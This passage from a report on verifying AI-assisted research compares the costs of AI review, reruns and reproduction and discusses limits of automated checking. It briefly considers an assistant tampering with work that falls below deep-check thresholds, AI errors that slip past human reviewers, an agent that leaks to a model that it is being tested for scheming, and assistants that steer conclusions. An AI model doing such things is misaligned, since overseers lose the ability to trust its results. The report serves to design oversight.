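A lab should therefore treat the overlap estimate as a minimum. It can test the method by planting errors that the reviewers don't know about. If the reviewers miss many more of them than the overlap predicts, they probably share a blind spot.

### What the checks cost

The following averages come from different tasks and models, so they give only a rough idea of relative cost.

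| Check | What the test involved | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| AI review | A small code change | About $0.09 |
| AI review | A full pull request | $2.97 and 9.8 minutes |
| AI rerun | A social science replication package | $1.67 |
| AI rerun or reimplementation | One result from a machine-learning paper | $12.21 |
| AI reproduction | A biological AI tool | $21.06 |
| Human reproduction and robustness checks | An economics or political science article | 13 working days |

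The lowest cost figure comes from *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), in which 270 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $23.30. Yang and colleagues' reviewer checked larger changes and could search the whole project.

*PaperRepro* (2026) provides the social science figure, from a test on 30 packages. Using a different model to run the code cut the cost from $1.67 to $0.81, but also cut the share of packages the system could run from 72% to 48%. A cheaper check may therefore just leave more work for people.

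The biological tools come from *ReproBAIT* (2026). Computing time made up about half of the $21.06. The average for a single model and tool ranged from $2.33 to $54.28, so a lab should measure its own costs before setting a budget.

Reimplementation costs more than the table suggests because it often fails. Without the original code, the AI agents tested by Salunkhe and colleagues reproduced only 13 results in 132 attempts. If each attempt cost the overall average, each success cost about $124. In 38 of the attempts, the main problem was avoidable. The agent implemented the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers.

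For larger experiments, computing time becomes the main expense. *MatHarness* (2026) describes an AI system for materials research whose simulations took about 970 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, the rate Salunkhe and colleagues used for their processors, this would cost about $1,940. The researchers estimate that all the AI calls, including an audit of every step, cost no more than a few tens of dollars. A lab that could rarely afford to repeat such a project could still afford to have an AI model read the log of every one.

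Spending more on computing does not always make a review much better. In Yang and colleagues' tests, instructions encouraging the reviewer to explore the project more widely improved its performance by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. Using several agents improved it by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

The price of a check also excludes the cost of investigating its alarms. If a lab reviews 1,000 projects at $2.97 each, the reviews cost $2,970. If they raise the 107 alarms from the earlier example, and each takes half a working day to investigate at $500 a day, the investigations cost $26,750, about nine times as much. Lowering the false-positive rate could therefore save far more than switching to a cheaper model.

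A public event in the summer of 2026 showed that low-cost checks can cover many papers but leave much unresolved. ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to test papers from the conference with coding agents, and offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 who asked. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days, and that an automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of them. But independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, and someone would have to examine each of those to find out which team was right.

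### Which checks to run first

Small groups and large labs should both start with checks that need few resources and make later checks possible. Before an experiment starts, they should write down the final comparison they plan to make and have the logs and raw responses saved where the assistant can't edit them. Once it ends, they should rerun the code and give the saved responses to a second scorer. An AI review comes next, because the reviewer can then use the plan, the logs and any disagreements between the scorers.

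| | Small group | Large lab |
|---|---|---|
| Every result | Protected logs, a short written plan, a rerun and a second scorer | The same checks, run automatically, plus an AI review of the code and logs |
| A random sample | A colleague reads the evaluation code of one project a month | Staff read full logs, and others plant errors to measure the checks |
| Results that decide what gets built or released | Reviews by two companies' models, a test with the baseline under both names, and a colleague who questions the design | An independent reimplementation, new seeds, tests of other reasonable designs, and a review by people who know the field |

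A small group can afford most of these checks. For an experiment of the size that Salunkhe and colleagues tested, one rerun and two AI reviews would cost less than $20 at the prices above. When a rerun would require retraining a large model, the group can rescore the saved responses and repeat only a small version of the training.

A large lab can automate more but must decide which projects get its experts' time. Suppose it runs 1,000 such projects a year. Rerunning them all and having an AI review each one would cost about $15,000 in total. Suppose also that 20 of them determine what the lab builds or releases. Giving each of those 20 the 13 days of human work in the table above would add 260 working days, or roughly one full-time job. Doing the same for all 1,000 would require about 50 people.

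Results that persuade the lab not to build something also count as important. The random sample has to cover less important work too, or an assistant could safely tamper with anything below the threshold for a deep check.

Testing other reasonable designs has become more practical. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used AI agents to re-estimate the main claims of 324 finance papers under 62,409 combinations of defensible choices, such as which controls to include. In 50 of the 306 papers that reported a positive or negative effect, there was a single choice for which the claim held in at least half of the combinations under one option and in no more than a tenth under another.

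In the running example, a lab could vary the number of tuning runs, the metric and the benchmark in the same way. A study can fail some of these tests and still be right. Gao and Xiao warn that a true effect can lose significance when an option adds noise, and their agents, often using newer versions of the data, reproduced only 42% of the original estimates.

### Can checking keep up with AI research?

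Some researchers expect cheap automated checks to keep pace with the amount of research that AI produces. Their best argument is that the same models do the research and the reviewing, so reviewers get better and cheaper as research assistants do. In Yang and colleagues' test, the share of bugs that AI reviewers caught rose from 47.7% with a model from February 2026 to 71.9% with one from July. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's reviewers improved even faster on economics papers, while the cost of reaching a given recall fell sharply.

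*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that human code review is no longer worth its cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. As AI reviewers find more defects, fewer remain for people to catch, but a person's time costs as much as before.

Human review may still be worthwhile for important research. In Yang and colleagues' data, adding human reviewers to the best AI reviewer raised the share of bugs caught from 71.9% to 82.1%. That gain may not justify having people read every minor change, but it could easily justify having them read the code behind a decision to release a model.

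*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. It describes some alignment tasks as fuzzy, meaning that they have no clear criteria for success to check results against, and argues that human judgement is systematically flawed on the hardest of these. One such task is deciding whether a model that behaves honestly in tests will also do so when the stakes are high.

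Suppose a paper claims that a new training method makes a model more honest, based on a test of 1,000 questions. The code reruns, the scorers agree, a second team gets the same score from the description, and the researchers followed their plan. All five practices compare the work with some reference, such as the written method or another program, but none shows that the 1,000 questions measure honesty. If the questions don't, the paper could pass every check and still lead a company to release a dangerous model.

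Bowkis and colleagues argue that such mistakes may be harder to find when AI makes them than when human researchers do, even if the AI is not trying to sabotage anything. Training rewards research that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people don't notice. Models may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming.

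They also worry about how people combine results. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance could be as high as 10%. A reviewer could check each paper carefully and find nothing to correct.

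In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. That may come too late for alignment research if a mistake has already led a company to release a dangerous model. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. The most direct way to test whether a powerful model is safe is to give it real power and see what it does.

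The tests of AI reviewers are weak evidence against this argument. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately excluded questions about whether experiments were adequate, controls were missing or the interpretation was sound, because these questions are hard to quantify and often have no agreed answer. A reviewer that catches 99% of planted errors could therefore still be poor at judging what a result means.

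In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the two sides. He points out that much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, and that people have a fairly good record of evaluating ordinary science. He worries more about other kinds, which may be much harder to evaluate.

The optimists have the stronger case for comparisons like the running example, which tests only whether one method answers more questions correctly than another. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that research on improving a model's abilities usually has measurable goals and quick feedback. But they add that tasks that look clear-cut can involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to test for and how to present the results. An assistant that makes those choices can influence the conclusion even when all its code is correct.
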